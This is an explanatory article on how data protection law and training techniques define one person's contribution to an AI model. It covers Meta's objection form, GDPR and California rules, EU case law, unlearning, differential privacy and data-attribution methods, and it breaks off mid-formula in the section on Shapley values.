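# What counts as one person's contribution to a trained model

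## What an objection or an erasure request asks of a trained model

Companies train AI models such as chatbots and image generators on very large collections of text, pictures, audio and video, much of which comes from identifiable people or is about them. Under data protection law, most prominently the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can object to this use of their data or ask a company to erase it, and some want an existing model to forget them. Each request assumes that somebody can separate one person's data from everyone else's. This is fairly easy for posts the person wrote. But when the item is a friend's photograph of the two of them, an email from somebody else or the minutes of a club meeting, it is unclear whose data it is, and what the person gets from the request depends on the answer.

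### Meta's scheme follows the account

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, offers its European users a form for objecting to AI training. In April 2025, Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* that it would train its models on public posts and comments by adults in the EU, and on people's exchanges with its chatbot, Meta AI. It said it would notify users and send them a link to the form.

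HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) shows the limits of the objection form. It is a page of questions and answers from Hamburg's data protection authority, published on 27 May 2025, the day Meta had set for the start of training. Users can object without giving reasons, and the objection takes effect once Meta confirms it. It covers every account the user has linked in Meta's Accounts Centre, but each unlinked account needs its own objection. It "does not include the photos or posts that concern you" on other people's accounts, so whether Meta trains on a friend's photo of you depends on whether the friend has objected. The authority advises asking the friend to object, or requesting deletion of the photo.

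Objections also apply only to future training. HmbBfDI wrote that if Meta has already trained on someone's data, a later objection cannot reverse this, because with current technology nobody can remove the data's influence from the model. An objection made in August 2025, for example, had no effect on training that took place in June.

Under Meta's own notices, too, an objection may not cover what other people post. A personal website preserves a copy of the objection form from July 2025, in which Meta warned that it might still process information about people "even if you object or don't use our Products", such as when they appear in an image that someone else shares publicly or are mentioned in someone else's public post or caption. The British online-safety charity SWGfL quoted almost the same two examples from Meta's 2024 wording, so the exception is not limited to one version of the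 form. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in a version that includes a notice for United States residents, has no passage on what happens to people who object, but it lists public content that "you or others create or share" among the material for developing AI. A copy of Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated on 23 July, has the same phrase.

(On one point the two accounts of the scheme differ. HmbBfDI wrote that users could not object to training on their chatbot conversations, whereas in the saved form Meta promised to leave these out too. Meta may have widened the objection in the weeks between.)

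There is a reasonable case for limiting an objection to posts from the objector's own account. A company can check who controls an account and automatically apply the objection to everything posted from it. This limit also lets Bob decide about his photo, which he may want used. But the person in the photo has no say except through Bob, and may not know that the photo exists.

People without an account have to use a separate form, which according to HmbBfDI asks for more detail and for supporting documents. Saltman's *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*, a blog post from a firm that sells deletion software, quotes Meta as saying that it does not link third-party material to any Meta account and offers no way to access, correct or delete personal information in it. The quoted statement may not apply in every country. If the vendor quoted it accurately, Meta has no account to which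 it could attach a request about scraped web pages or licensed datasets.

The same problem is sharper with private messages, because one participant's choice can bring in what another participant wrote. Meta states that it does not train on private messages with friends and family "unless you or someone in the chat chooses to share those messages" with its AI features. In a clarification of 27 March 2026, it added that it may train on messages shared this way.

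Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises some global technology companies for the whole EU, addressed this situation in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026). An AI agent here is a system that acts for its user, for instance by reading and answering email. It also reads the messages of anyone who writes to that user, and they probably don't know it exists. Several companies had planned to train models on data extracted from private messages through such tools. The regulator told them that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, and obtained their commitments not to do it.

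The Data Protection Commission did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether the commitments override Meta's exception for shared messages. A right to object is of little use to people who don't know there is anything to object to. The regulator had the companies exclude a whole category of material rather than try to make the right work for them. Excluding a whole category doesn't require anyone to decide which of the two correspondents an email belongs to.

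Outside private messages, objection is likely to remain the main tool in Europe. Meta relies on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets an organisation process personal data without consent but gives people a right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR. EU member states agreed on 21 October 2026 to name legitimate interests explicitly in the GDPR as a ground for AI development, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). This is only their negotiating position, and the text could still change. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

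### Alice and the records around her

Suppose a developer trains a model on a large collection of records, where a record is one item of training data: a post, a photo with its caption, an email or a fixed-length stretch of text. Forty are posts from Alice's account, and another 20 are records by other people that mention or show her. The collection also holds two things that do not mention her but still bear on her.

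| Item | Who made it | Connection to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 40 posts | Alice | She published them from her own account |
| A photo | Bob | It shows the two of them together |
| An email | Carol | Carol wrote it to her |
| A repost | Dave | It repeats one of her 40 posts word for word |
| Minutes of a meeting | A club | They mention her |
| 16 other records | Various people | They mention or show her |
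| A genetic record | Her sister Erin | It does not name Alice, but the sisters share much of their DNA |
| A regularity about people in her town | Nobody in particular | It emerges from many residents' records and may well hold for her |

An attribution rule determines which people a record counts as belonging to. Meta's rule in effect assigns a record to the account that posted it. If the developer in the example uses the same rule, Alice's objection removes 40 records and leaves the other 20. Dave's repost is the most awkward of these, because it keeps the sentences from Alice's removed post in the training data. To have more records removed, Alice would have to follow the Hamburg advice and approach up to 20 people and organisations, after finding out what each of them holds.

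Other rules would count more as Alice's contribution. One could count every record that names or depicts her, including Bob's photo and the club's minutes, but that would let her decide about material that is also Bob's. A broader rule could also count Erin's genetic record. The regularity about the town is not a record, and deleting any one resident's data would hardly change it. What a developer can do about these is a separate question from which of them the law treats as Alice's personal data.

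### How training turns records into weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what it produces for a given input. Training starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them in small steps. For a language model, the training program first cuts the records into tokens. On its transparency page Meta describes a token as a word or part of a word, a piece of an image or some milliseconds of video, and gives the scale of its training data as trillions of tokens. The program then takes a small batch of records and has the model assign probabilities to each next token. It measures how far these were from the tokens that actually came next, and works out for every weight in which direction a small change would reduce the error. Then it makes that change and takes the next batch. In symbols,

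$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, g_t(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $g_t$ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase in error, averaged over the records in the batch. (Real systems use more elaborate versions of this step, but the elaborations don't matter here.)

Suppose one of Alice's posts is in the batch at step 1,000. It contributes one term to an average, and that average shifts many weights by tiny amounts. The same weights shift again at the next step in response to other people's records. No weight is set aside for Alice. The training data usually has no field stating whom a record concerns, either. Meta trains mostly on unlabelled material, which may include names, but only as tokens like any others in the text.

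Logging the exact shift caused by Alice's post and subtracting it at the end does not produce the model that training without her post would have produced, because $g_t$ depends on $\theta_t$. After step 1,000 the program computes every gradient at slightly different weights than it would have without the post, so the change that Bob's photo makes at step 5,000 is also slightly different. Subtracting Alice's one term leaves these later differences in place.

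In *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), the French data protection authority, CNIL, described the contribution of each piece of data to a neural network as diffuse, and judged that a developer cannot in general identify the weights that correspond to a particular person. Some simpler models are exceptions. A support vector machine, for example, is a classifier that can keep some of its training examples as part of the model, and a developer can look these up. With a neural network, a developer can sometimes test whether the model has learned something about a person, by querying it or by running attacks that try to infer whether a given record was in the training data. A positive test still doesn't locate the information in the weights.

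Alice's share of the data would be tiny. If her 40 posts average 50 tokens, they come to 2,000 tokens, or two parts in a billion of a one-trillion-token collection. They could still leave a trace, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Models are more likely to reproduce a passage that occurs more than once, as Alice's post does thanks to Dave.

### Objection, erasure and unlearning

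On a help page about GDPR objections in general, Meta defines an objection as a request to stop processing personal data for a specific purpose. Meta says this is different from a request for deletion, and that "I want you to stop using my name" would not qualify because it identifies a piece of information rather than a purpose. So the objector names the purpose, and the company decides which data fall under it. If Alice objects to AI training, her 40 posts stay on Facebook for her friends to read, and Meta leaves them out of its next training run but doesn't change any existing model.

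Erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR concerns stored data. Meta treats it as a further step after a successful objection, but people must request it when they submit the objection. Deleting a post from Alice's profile does not by itself delete the copy in a training dataset. CNIL holds that people must be able to exercise their rights over training datasets and over models that do not count as anonymous. A developer that cannot tell whose data it holds need not collect identifiers just to answer such requests, but people can supply something that helps identify them, such as a username or a picture.

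Erasing every stored copy of a person's posts does not change the weights already computed from them. CNIL therefore recommends leaving a reasonable interval between assembling a dataset and training on it, so that people can object or request erasure while it can still have its full effect. Meta's notifications began in April 2025, and training was due to start on 27 May.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain records or knowledge. The two regulators seem to disagree about whether this is possible. HmbBfDI wrote that training incorporates data into a model irrevocably. Ten months earlier, CNIL had told developers to consider retraining the model without the data unless this would be disproportionate, which would depend mainly on how sensitive the data are and on the harm if the model disclosed them. CNIL allowed developers to group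 requests and retrain periodically, as long as they respond within one month, which they can extend by two months.

The two positions are compatible if one reads the Hamburg statement as being about the existing model, since retraining replaces that model rather than repairing it. A developer that still has the data can always retrain in principle, but retraining a very large model is so expensive that one person's request would rarely justify it. The developer may also no longer have the data. According to CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights*, a developer that cannot identify the people in its training data does not have to keep the data just to answer requests, for instance by retraining. Deleting a dataset early is normally good for privacy, but here it also rules out retraining, the only remedy that would certainly work.

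### A test for removal, and a promise made in advance

Retraining is also the usual standard for judging methods that need less computation. The forget set is the set of records whose influence a request is meant to remove from the model. By the retraining standard, the model after removal should be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the forget set. Since training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the records, the test compares the two procedures by which models each might produce and how likely each model is. Formal definitions of "indistinguishable" vary in strictness.

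The forget set is an input to this test. If the developer uses the account rule, Alice's forget set consists of her 40 posts, and the comparison model is still trained on Dave's repost. An unlearning method could meet the standard perfectly and yield a model that reproduces Alice's post word for word. The model could also repeat what Carol's email and the club's minutes reveal about Alice.

Differential privacy (DP) approaches the matter from the other side, with a guarantee that the developer builds into training before anyone makes a request. Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some deliberate randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be adjacent datasets, meaning that they differ by exactly one privacy unit. The unit is whatever the designer has chosen to protect, for example one record or all the records of one user. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if,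 for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The inequality means that adding, removing or replacing one unit barely changes how likely any outcome is. $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limit the size of the change, and smaller values mean stronger protection. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one unit can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely in relative terms, because $e^{0.1}$ is about 1.105. Suppose that, without the unit, training has a 10% chance of producing a model that completes a certain prompt with Alice's address. With the unit, the chance is at most about 11.05%. The inequality also holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged, so the chance is at least about 9.05%. A positive $\delta$ raises the upper limit by a fixed amount, which is 0.0001 of a percentage point when $\delta$ is one in a million.

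If the model would have come out almost the same without a unit, the existing model is already close, in the sense of the inequality, to one retrained without that unit. But this closeness holds for the unit the designer chose, which may not cover all of a person's words. Suppose the unit is everything from one account, and $D'$ is the dataset without Alice's account. Dave's repost of her words is in both $D$ and $D'$, so the factor of 1.105 compares two training runs that both included those words.

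## Which data belong to a person: five possible boundaries

Dave's repost consists of Alice's words, but Dave sent it. If a developer goes by the sender, the repost is Dave's, and if it goes by the author, the repost is Alice's. Five attribution rules cover most of what people have in mind when they talk about somebody's data:

- The account boundary: a record belongs to Alice if it was sent from an account she controls.
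- The authorship boundary: a record belongs to Alice if it contains words, pictures or other material that she created, whoever posted it.
- The mention boundary: a record belongs to Alice if it names her or shows her.
- The relation boundary: information belongs to Alice if it relates to her and somebody could identify her, either from the information itself or by combining it with other information.
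- The inference boundary: a record belongs to Alice if a reader could use it to guess some fact about her more accurately than before.

Here is how each would sort the items in the example.

| Item | Account | Authorship | Mention | Relation | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's 40 posts | Yes | Yes | Only those that name or show her | Yes | Yes |
| Bob's photo | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
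| Carol's email | No | No | Yes | Yes, as far as it concerns Alice | Yes |
| Dave's repost | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The club's minutes | No | No | Yes | Yes, the passages about her | Yes |
| 16 other records | No | No | Yes | Yes, the parts about her | Yes |
| Erin's genetic record | No | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
| The regularity about the town | No | No | No | No, until someone applies it to her | Yes, along with the residents' records behind it |
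| Records counted | 40 | 41 | 20, plus some of her posts | 60, perhaps 61 | 61, plus those of many residents |

The account boundary, which Meta uses, is the easiest to apply, but it leaves out a third of the 60 records that Alice made or that mention or show her. It also extends her objection to material that isn't really hers, such as a photo Bob took that she uploaded or an email of Carol's that she pasted into a post. When a couple shares an account, this boundary cannot separate one partner's posts from the other's.

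Authorship adds only Dave's repost. A developer can find word-for-word copies by searching for matching text, but paraphrases and anything Alice wrote anonymously are harder to find. This boundary leaves out everything others have written about her, which may well be what she most wants removed. It also wrongly includes what she has written about others. If Alice were the club's secretary, the minutes would count as her data, including what they reveal about every other member.

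The mention boundary is probably closest to what people mean when they ask a model to forget them, but it can miss much of what they wrote themselves. A post Alice wrote about her morning run doesn't contain her name unless the developer kept her username next to the text. The boundary also misses descriptions that identify her without naming her, such as "the dentist's elder daughter". If the developer only matches names, it includes records about other women with the same name. It also counts an entire list of 3,000 marathon finishers as Alice's data because one line names her.

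The relation boundary is the hardest of the five to automate because the developer has to consider what a piece of information conveys and who could identify the person. It excludes general patterns, even ones that happen to describe Alice well. It counts much of Carol's email as Alice's data, although Carol wrote every word, so whether it includes too much depends on one's view of shared material.

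The inference boundary includes almost everything. Suppose the records of Alice's neighbours suggest that people on her street take the 7:40 train. Each neighbour's record then counts as Alice's data, and her posts count as theirs. With enough data, most people would have a claim to most records, so a developer could not delete one person's data without deleting a large part of everybody else's.

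### European law and the "relating to" test

The GDPR uses the relation boundary. Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The person must be alive, as the glossary in the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) states. A letter from Alice's late grandmother is therefore personal data only as far as it relates to living people.

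The leading case on "relating to" is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, had failed an exam and in 2010 asked the examining body for all the personal data it held on him. It withheld his exam script because it believed the script contained no personal data, and the Irish data protection commissioner agreed. The court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Nowak's answers met all three criteria. Their content reflected what he knew and how he thought, the examiners had collected them to assess him, and their use could determine whether he entered the profession.

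The examiner's comments on the script are a better parallel to what Bob, Carol and the club produced. The Court held that these comments also related to Nowak, because they assessed him. SCL's *CJEU*, a report from a British society for technology law, reproduces the Court's reasoning that this remains true even though the comments also relate to the examiner, so one sentence can be the personal data of two people at once. The Court added that a candidate may be entitled to have both the answers and the comments destroyed after a certain time, so one person can sometimes require the erasure of words that another person wrote.

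The judgment also helps classify the regularity about Alice's town. The Court contrasted an exam, which is meant to establish how a specific person performs, with a representative survey, which is meant to yield information that doesn't depend on any one respondent. The regularity is like a survey result and relates to nobody in particular. But if an insurer uses it to estimate something about Alice, the estimate probably relates to her.

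Erin's genetic record is harder to assign to one person because it also reveals something about her sister, whom anyone who knows the family could identify. In 2004, the EU's data protection authorities discussed, but did not settle, whether relatives should count as data subjects in their own right, with all the rights that follow, or should have only a more limited right to information.

In an earlier case, *YS and Others* (C-141/12, 2014), the Court drew the boundary more tightly. People who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal notes in which officials had analysed their applications. The Court held that the facts about the applicants in these notes, such as their names and nationalities, were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. The right of access exists partly so that people can check whether data about them are accurate, and applicants can't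 check a legal analysis in that way.

*Nowak* seems slightly inconsistent with this, since a candidate can't correct an examiner's judgement either. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two is to look at what the writer was assessing. The examiner assessed Nowak, whereas the Dutch officials interpreted a statute and applied it to facts. Suppose the club's minutes record that Alice is two months behind with her fees, that rule 7 bars members in arrears from voting, and that the treasurer finds her unreliable. The first and third statements are her personal data, but the second is the committee's interpretation of a rule and is not.

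The legal boundary can therefore fall within a single record, but a forget set consists of whole records. A developer who grants Alice's request has to either delete the minutes, including whatever they contain about other members, or remove only the passages about her.

*EDPS v SRB* concerned the other half of the definition, whether anybody can identify the person. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the SRB invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It then passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each commenter's name with a code and keeping the key that linked codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters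 about the transfer. A lower court annulled that finding in 2023, but the Court of Justice of the European Union set the annulment aside in 2025 (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*).

According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), personal opinions necessarily relate to the person who holds them, and pseudonymised data are not always personal data from the recipient's point of view. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) adds that an organisation's duty to inform people depends on whether it can identify them when it collects the data. The SRB could identify the people who gave the opinions, so it had to inform them, whether or not Deloitte could identify anybody. The Court decided the case under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation and the GDPR define personal data identically, as Baker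 Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out.

Suppose a platform gives an AI lab Alice's 40 posts with a random code in place of her name. The posts that express opinions relate to her simply because they are her opinions, and they remain personal data for the platform. They are personal data for the lab only if it has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify her. It often does when the posts are public, because someone can search for a distinctive sentence and find her profile.

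### California asks where the business got the data

The California Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information about as broadly as the GDPR does, but its right to delete is much narrower. A consumer can ask a business to delete personal information about her that it collected "from the consumer", which is close to the account boundary. On a social network, Alice's request would cover her 40 posts but not Bob's photo or the club's minutes, because the network got those from Bob and the club.

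A developer that scraped her posts from the web did not collect them from her, so the right to delete doesn't seem to cover even her own words. Her public posts may also fall outside the Act because information doesn't count as personal if the business reasonably believes that the consumer lawfully made it available to the general public.

Inferences show the same gap between what is about a person and what she can delete. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a consumer can ask to see the inferences a business has drawn about her, since these are personal information. But she can't require the business to delete them, because it produced them and did not collect them from her. A separate law, the Delete Act, partly fills the gap for data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since August 2026, brokers have had to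 process deletion requests that residents file through a single state website, and these requests cover information from sources other than the resident.

California also treats some data about a group as personal information. The Act's definition includes information about a household, meaning people who live at the same address and share devices or services. But the rights to see, correct and delete information don't apply to household data. If Alice and Erin share a flat, neither can demand that a company delete a smart thermostat log that doesn't tell them apart. The state's first regulations under the Act let household members have some of this information deleted if they all asked together. The later exclusion is simpler and prevents one flatmate from getting at another's data, but it leaves both without a remedy.

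Under another provision, a deletion request doesn't cover information about the consumer that "belongs to" another person, or that the business keeps on that person's behalf. Bob's private photo archive would be an example. The business may rely on what the requester tells it about her rights and doesn't have to look for other people who might have a claim.

### What the GDPR lets a person demand

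Under the GDPR, 60 of the records are at least partly Alice's personal data, but she may not be able to have all of them removed. One obstacle is Article 11, under which an organisation need not collect identifiers just to answer requests. If it can show that it cannot identify Alice, her rights of access, correction and erasure do not apply unless she supplies information that makes identification possible. Article 11 does not list the right to object, but under Article 12(2) the organisation can also decline an objection if it shows that it cannot identify her.

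Without this rule, a developer might have to run face recognition on every picture and authorship analysis on every text in case somebody made a request, which would leave it with a far more intrusive file on everyone than training requires. The drawback is that Alice has to find the records. Her username leads to her 40 posts and the wording of a post leads to Dave's repost, but she can hardly point the developer to minutes that she doesn't know exist.

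Other people's rights also limit what a person can claim. Under Article 15(4), which the Court quoted in *Nowak*, a person's right to a copy of her data must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. The right to erasure doesn't apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A developer can also refuse an objection under Article 21 if it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. Meta's form avoids this balancing because it covers only the objector's own accounts. For Bob's photo, the GDPR requires somebody to weigh Alice's interests against Bob's and the developer's, but it doesn't determine the result in advance.

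Developers' own rules can be much narrower than the legal definition. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes lists of billions of image links with their captions, which companies have used to train image generators. LAION says on its website that an entry is not personal data under the GDPR if a person's name appears only in the caption and the picture does not show them. It accepts requests to remove an entry when the picture shows the person.

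LAION's rule seems wrong as a statement of the law. Take a picture of a house with the caption "Alice Brown's home, 12 Mill Lane". The picture doesn't show Alice, but the caption connects a named woman with an address, and under *Nowak* a link through content is enough. The rule is more defensible when a caption contains only a common name, because nobody may be able to tell which Alice Brown it refers to. It is also practical, because a volunteer can quickly check whether a face appears in a picture. But it is narrower than even the mention boundary, which would count a name on its own.

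### Whether a model itself contains personal data

If a model's weights count as personal data, Alice can exercise her rights over the model itself. Otherwise, she can exercise them only over the training data and the model's outputs.

In a July 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, because they contain only weights and fragments of words, and neither conveys anything about a particular person. On this view, storing a model does not count as processing personal data, and a person cannot demand that the model be corrected or erased. She can still demand correction or erasure of the inputs and outputs of a product built on it. Unlawful training also does not by itself make it unlawful to use the finished model.

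This argument seems weak where a model can reproduce passages from its training data. A compressed file doesn't contain readable sentences either, but it plainly stores them. The authority's answer was that getting personal data out of a model may take attacks so laborious that nobody is reasonably likely to use them. That may be true of some models and false of others, so it supports testing each model better than it supports a general rule. (The authority's later statement, that training incorporates data into a model irrevocably, is compatible with its 2024 view only if "incorporates" refers to an influence on the weights and not to storage.)

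The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree on common positions, chose the case-by-case approach to deciding whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. A model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, the likelihood of someone extracting that person's data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining them through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities can consider evidence including the model's resistance to known attacks and the developer's use of privacy techniques such as differential privacy.

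Under this demanding test, a model isn't anonymous if it completes a simple prompt with Alice's address, which it learned from the club's minutes, however well it protects everybody else. The result can also change after release if somebody finds a better attack. But the test covers only what people can get out of the model, so a model could pass even if Alice's posts had shifted many of its weights.

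CNIL takes the same approach in its July 2025 guidance. It expects the developer of a model trained on personal data to analyse whether the model is anonymous, in most cases by attacking it, and to document the result. If the model is anonymous, Alice has none of the rights over it that CNIL would otherwise recognise.

Others start from the same technical difficulty as the Hamburg authority and reach the opposite conclusion. A month after the Hamburg paper, the campaign group Privacy International published an explainer, *Large language models and data protection*. It argues that language models threaten privacy partly because people cannot properly exercise their rights over them. Since January 2025, California's privacy act has specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

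The newest European guidance, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), deals with an earlier stage, when private organisations scrape personal data from outside sources to train generative models or reuse a dataset someone else has scraped. The board adopted it on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation. The guidelines don't cover an organisation's use of data it already holds, such as Meta's training on Facebook posts.

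The draft recommends that developers define precise criteria for what to collect, and exclude websites that by their nature contain certain kinds of data or that clearly oppose scraping. After collection, developers could filter the data again, anonymise them or pseudonymise them. They may not have to inform people individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

The chapter on specific GDPR provisions covers who is responsible, the data protection principles, the legal basis and sensitive data, but has no part on people's rights. The summary lists making those rights easier to exercise as one of several measures that can help a developer justify the scraping. Like the exclusion of private messages that the Irish regulator secured, the recommended filtering also protects people who never learn that a company has scraped a page about them.

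EPIC, an American privacy organisation, argued in comments announced on 30 October that the draft should go further. Its main complaint about the scope is that the recommendations don't cover companies that scrape data without intending them for AI training, especially data brokers. The recommendations do cover a developer who later buys such a dataset, but by then someone else has already decided what to collect.

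### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. As of early December 2026, the package has not changed the GDPR. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (Tar, 2026) reported that lawmakers in the European Parliament had presented a first draft report in July and would negotiate amendments after the summer. Talks on a final text can begin only once Parliament has settled its position, which is due in February.

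The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data. Under its draft recital, which appears in a collection of member states' comments (Council of the EU, 2026), information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. If that organisation passed the information to someone who could identify the person, it would become personal data only for the recipient. So Alice's posts could be personal data on the platform but not at a lab that received them with a code in place of her name, and her rights over that data would not extend to the lab.

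Supporters of the change can point to *EDPS v SRB*, where the Court accepted that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. According to *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, the aim was greater legal certainty, including about pseudonymised data. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, replied that the Court had ruled on very specific facts, which cannot support a general redefinition. EDRi has a point, because the Court didn't need to determine whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The SRB's duty to inform people did not depend on it. In a companion paper, EDRi warned that the change would fragment the law at the first step, when an organisation asks whether the GDPR applies.

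The EU's data protection authorities also objected. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

The member states dropped the new definition and kept the existing one, though they did not all agree. In comments from March collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Austria welcomed the decision, while Sweden wanted to keep discussing an updated definition. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading Parliament's work, also opposes changing the definition, according to Tar (2026), in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*. The relation boundary will therefore probably survive in its present form. However, the law professor Douwe Korff welcomes the withdrawal but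 warns that attempts to revive the proposal continue, according to a summary of his paper in Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026).

The member states want new provisions on pseudonymisation instead of the new definition. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that the EDPB is to give technical and legal guidance so that organisations apply such techniques consistently. Defenders of the Commission's version dislike this arrangement. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) complained in June that the Council was shortening the binding text and lengthening the explanatory recitals. In Barczentewicz's view, that gives more power to the regulators whose expansive interpretations had made the reform necessary. To anyone who thinks the regulators have interpreted the definition correctly, the arrangement looks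 like an advantage.

The Commission's other main proposal, to name legitimate interests explicitly as a ground for AI, leaves the boundary unchanged and concerns what companies may do with the data inside it. *AI* (2026), by noyb, the Austrian privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls the new article (88c in the Commission's text, 88bis in the Council's) a "digital expropriation". It argues that the article would make companies' use of personal data for AI lawful almost automatically, even when the data come from people who have never been their customers. noyb considers the Council's reference to the right to object worthless as a safeguard because that right would apply anyway.

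Irish minister Helen McEntee defended the agreement for the Council, saying that it would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Companies such as Meta already rely on legitimate interests, so the article might change less in practice than noyb fears. It would, however, make it harder to argue in court that AI training is not a legitimate interest. White mentions an opinion piece by the lawyer Lokke Moerel, who shares the aim of simplifying the rules but argued that the Commission's original proposals on AI training would create more problems than they solve.

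Accounts differ on Germany's vote. Rudl reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that Germany had wanted an impact assessment first. noyb counts Germany among the supporters. Both could be right if Germany backed the article on AI but rejected the package because of other parts, such as the rules on cookies.

Another amendment concerns sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or genetics, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that the Commission proposed a new exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the Council's presidency suggested limiting this exception to "incidental and residual" processing, where the developer did not set out to process such data. It would then cover a remark about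 Alice's asthma in a scraped post, but not Erin's genetic record if the developer had sought genetic data.

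## Contribution as a measured effect on the model

All five boundaries sort records without reference to the model. The causal answer defines Alice's contribution as the difference her data made to the model. To measure that difference, somebody has to decide what to measure and which records to remove, although the definition seems to avoid the argument over whether a photo is hers or Bob's, since a record that changed nothing would hardly matter, whoever it belonged to.

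### Leaving a record out

The leave-one-out effect of a record is the change in some measurement when a developer trains the model again without that record. Let $D$ be the training data, $z$ a record, and $V(D)$ the measurement for a model trained on $D$. The effect is

$$V(D) - V(D \setminus \{z\})$$

To measure the effect of a person's data, the developer removes all of that person's records at once. The measurement $V$ could be a score on a general test, or the probability that the model completes a prompt with Alice's address. Her 40 posts may have no effect on the test score but greatly raise the probability of the address, so her contribution depends on the measurement chosen.

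Each effect costs a full training run. Scoring every record in a collection of a billion would take a billion runs.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. It works out how the model's final weights would shift if the record counted slightly less in training, and extrapolates from there to full removal. If $L(q)$ is the model's error on some query text $q$, and the training data contain $n$ records, then removing $z$ raises that error by roughly

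$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the record's gradient, which describes how the record pulled on the weights. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. Its inverse converts the removal of that pull into a shift in the weights, and $\nabla L(q)$ converts the shift into a change in the error on $q$. The estimate is large when the record and the query pull the weights in the same direction, especially if the rest of the data constrain that direction weakly.

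The formula is a first-order approximation, accurate for a tiny reduction in the record's importance. Its derivation also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped error surface. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that this assumption usually fails for neural networks, because developers rarely train them to convergence and the surface is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Practical calculations can therefore measure something other than the effect of actually retraining the model. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes what they measure as a "proximal" response, which is roughly how the existing model would shift if it had to stay close to its present state.

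The other difficulty is the amount of computation. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, so the usual methods, such as TRAK and EK-FAC, replace it with cruder approximations. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead computes the influence exactly by differentiating backwards through the entire training run. This takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, for each prediction explained. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute by combining several predictions in one backward pass, but the largest language model tested has 92 million parameters.

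### Shapley values

*Data Shapley* (2019) rejects the leave-one-out effect as an unfair way to value data, and proposes the Shapley value from game theory. Imagine adding the sources of data one at a time in a random order and noting how much $V$ changes when source $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr]$$

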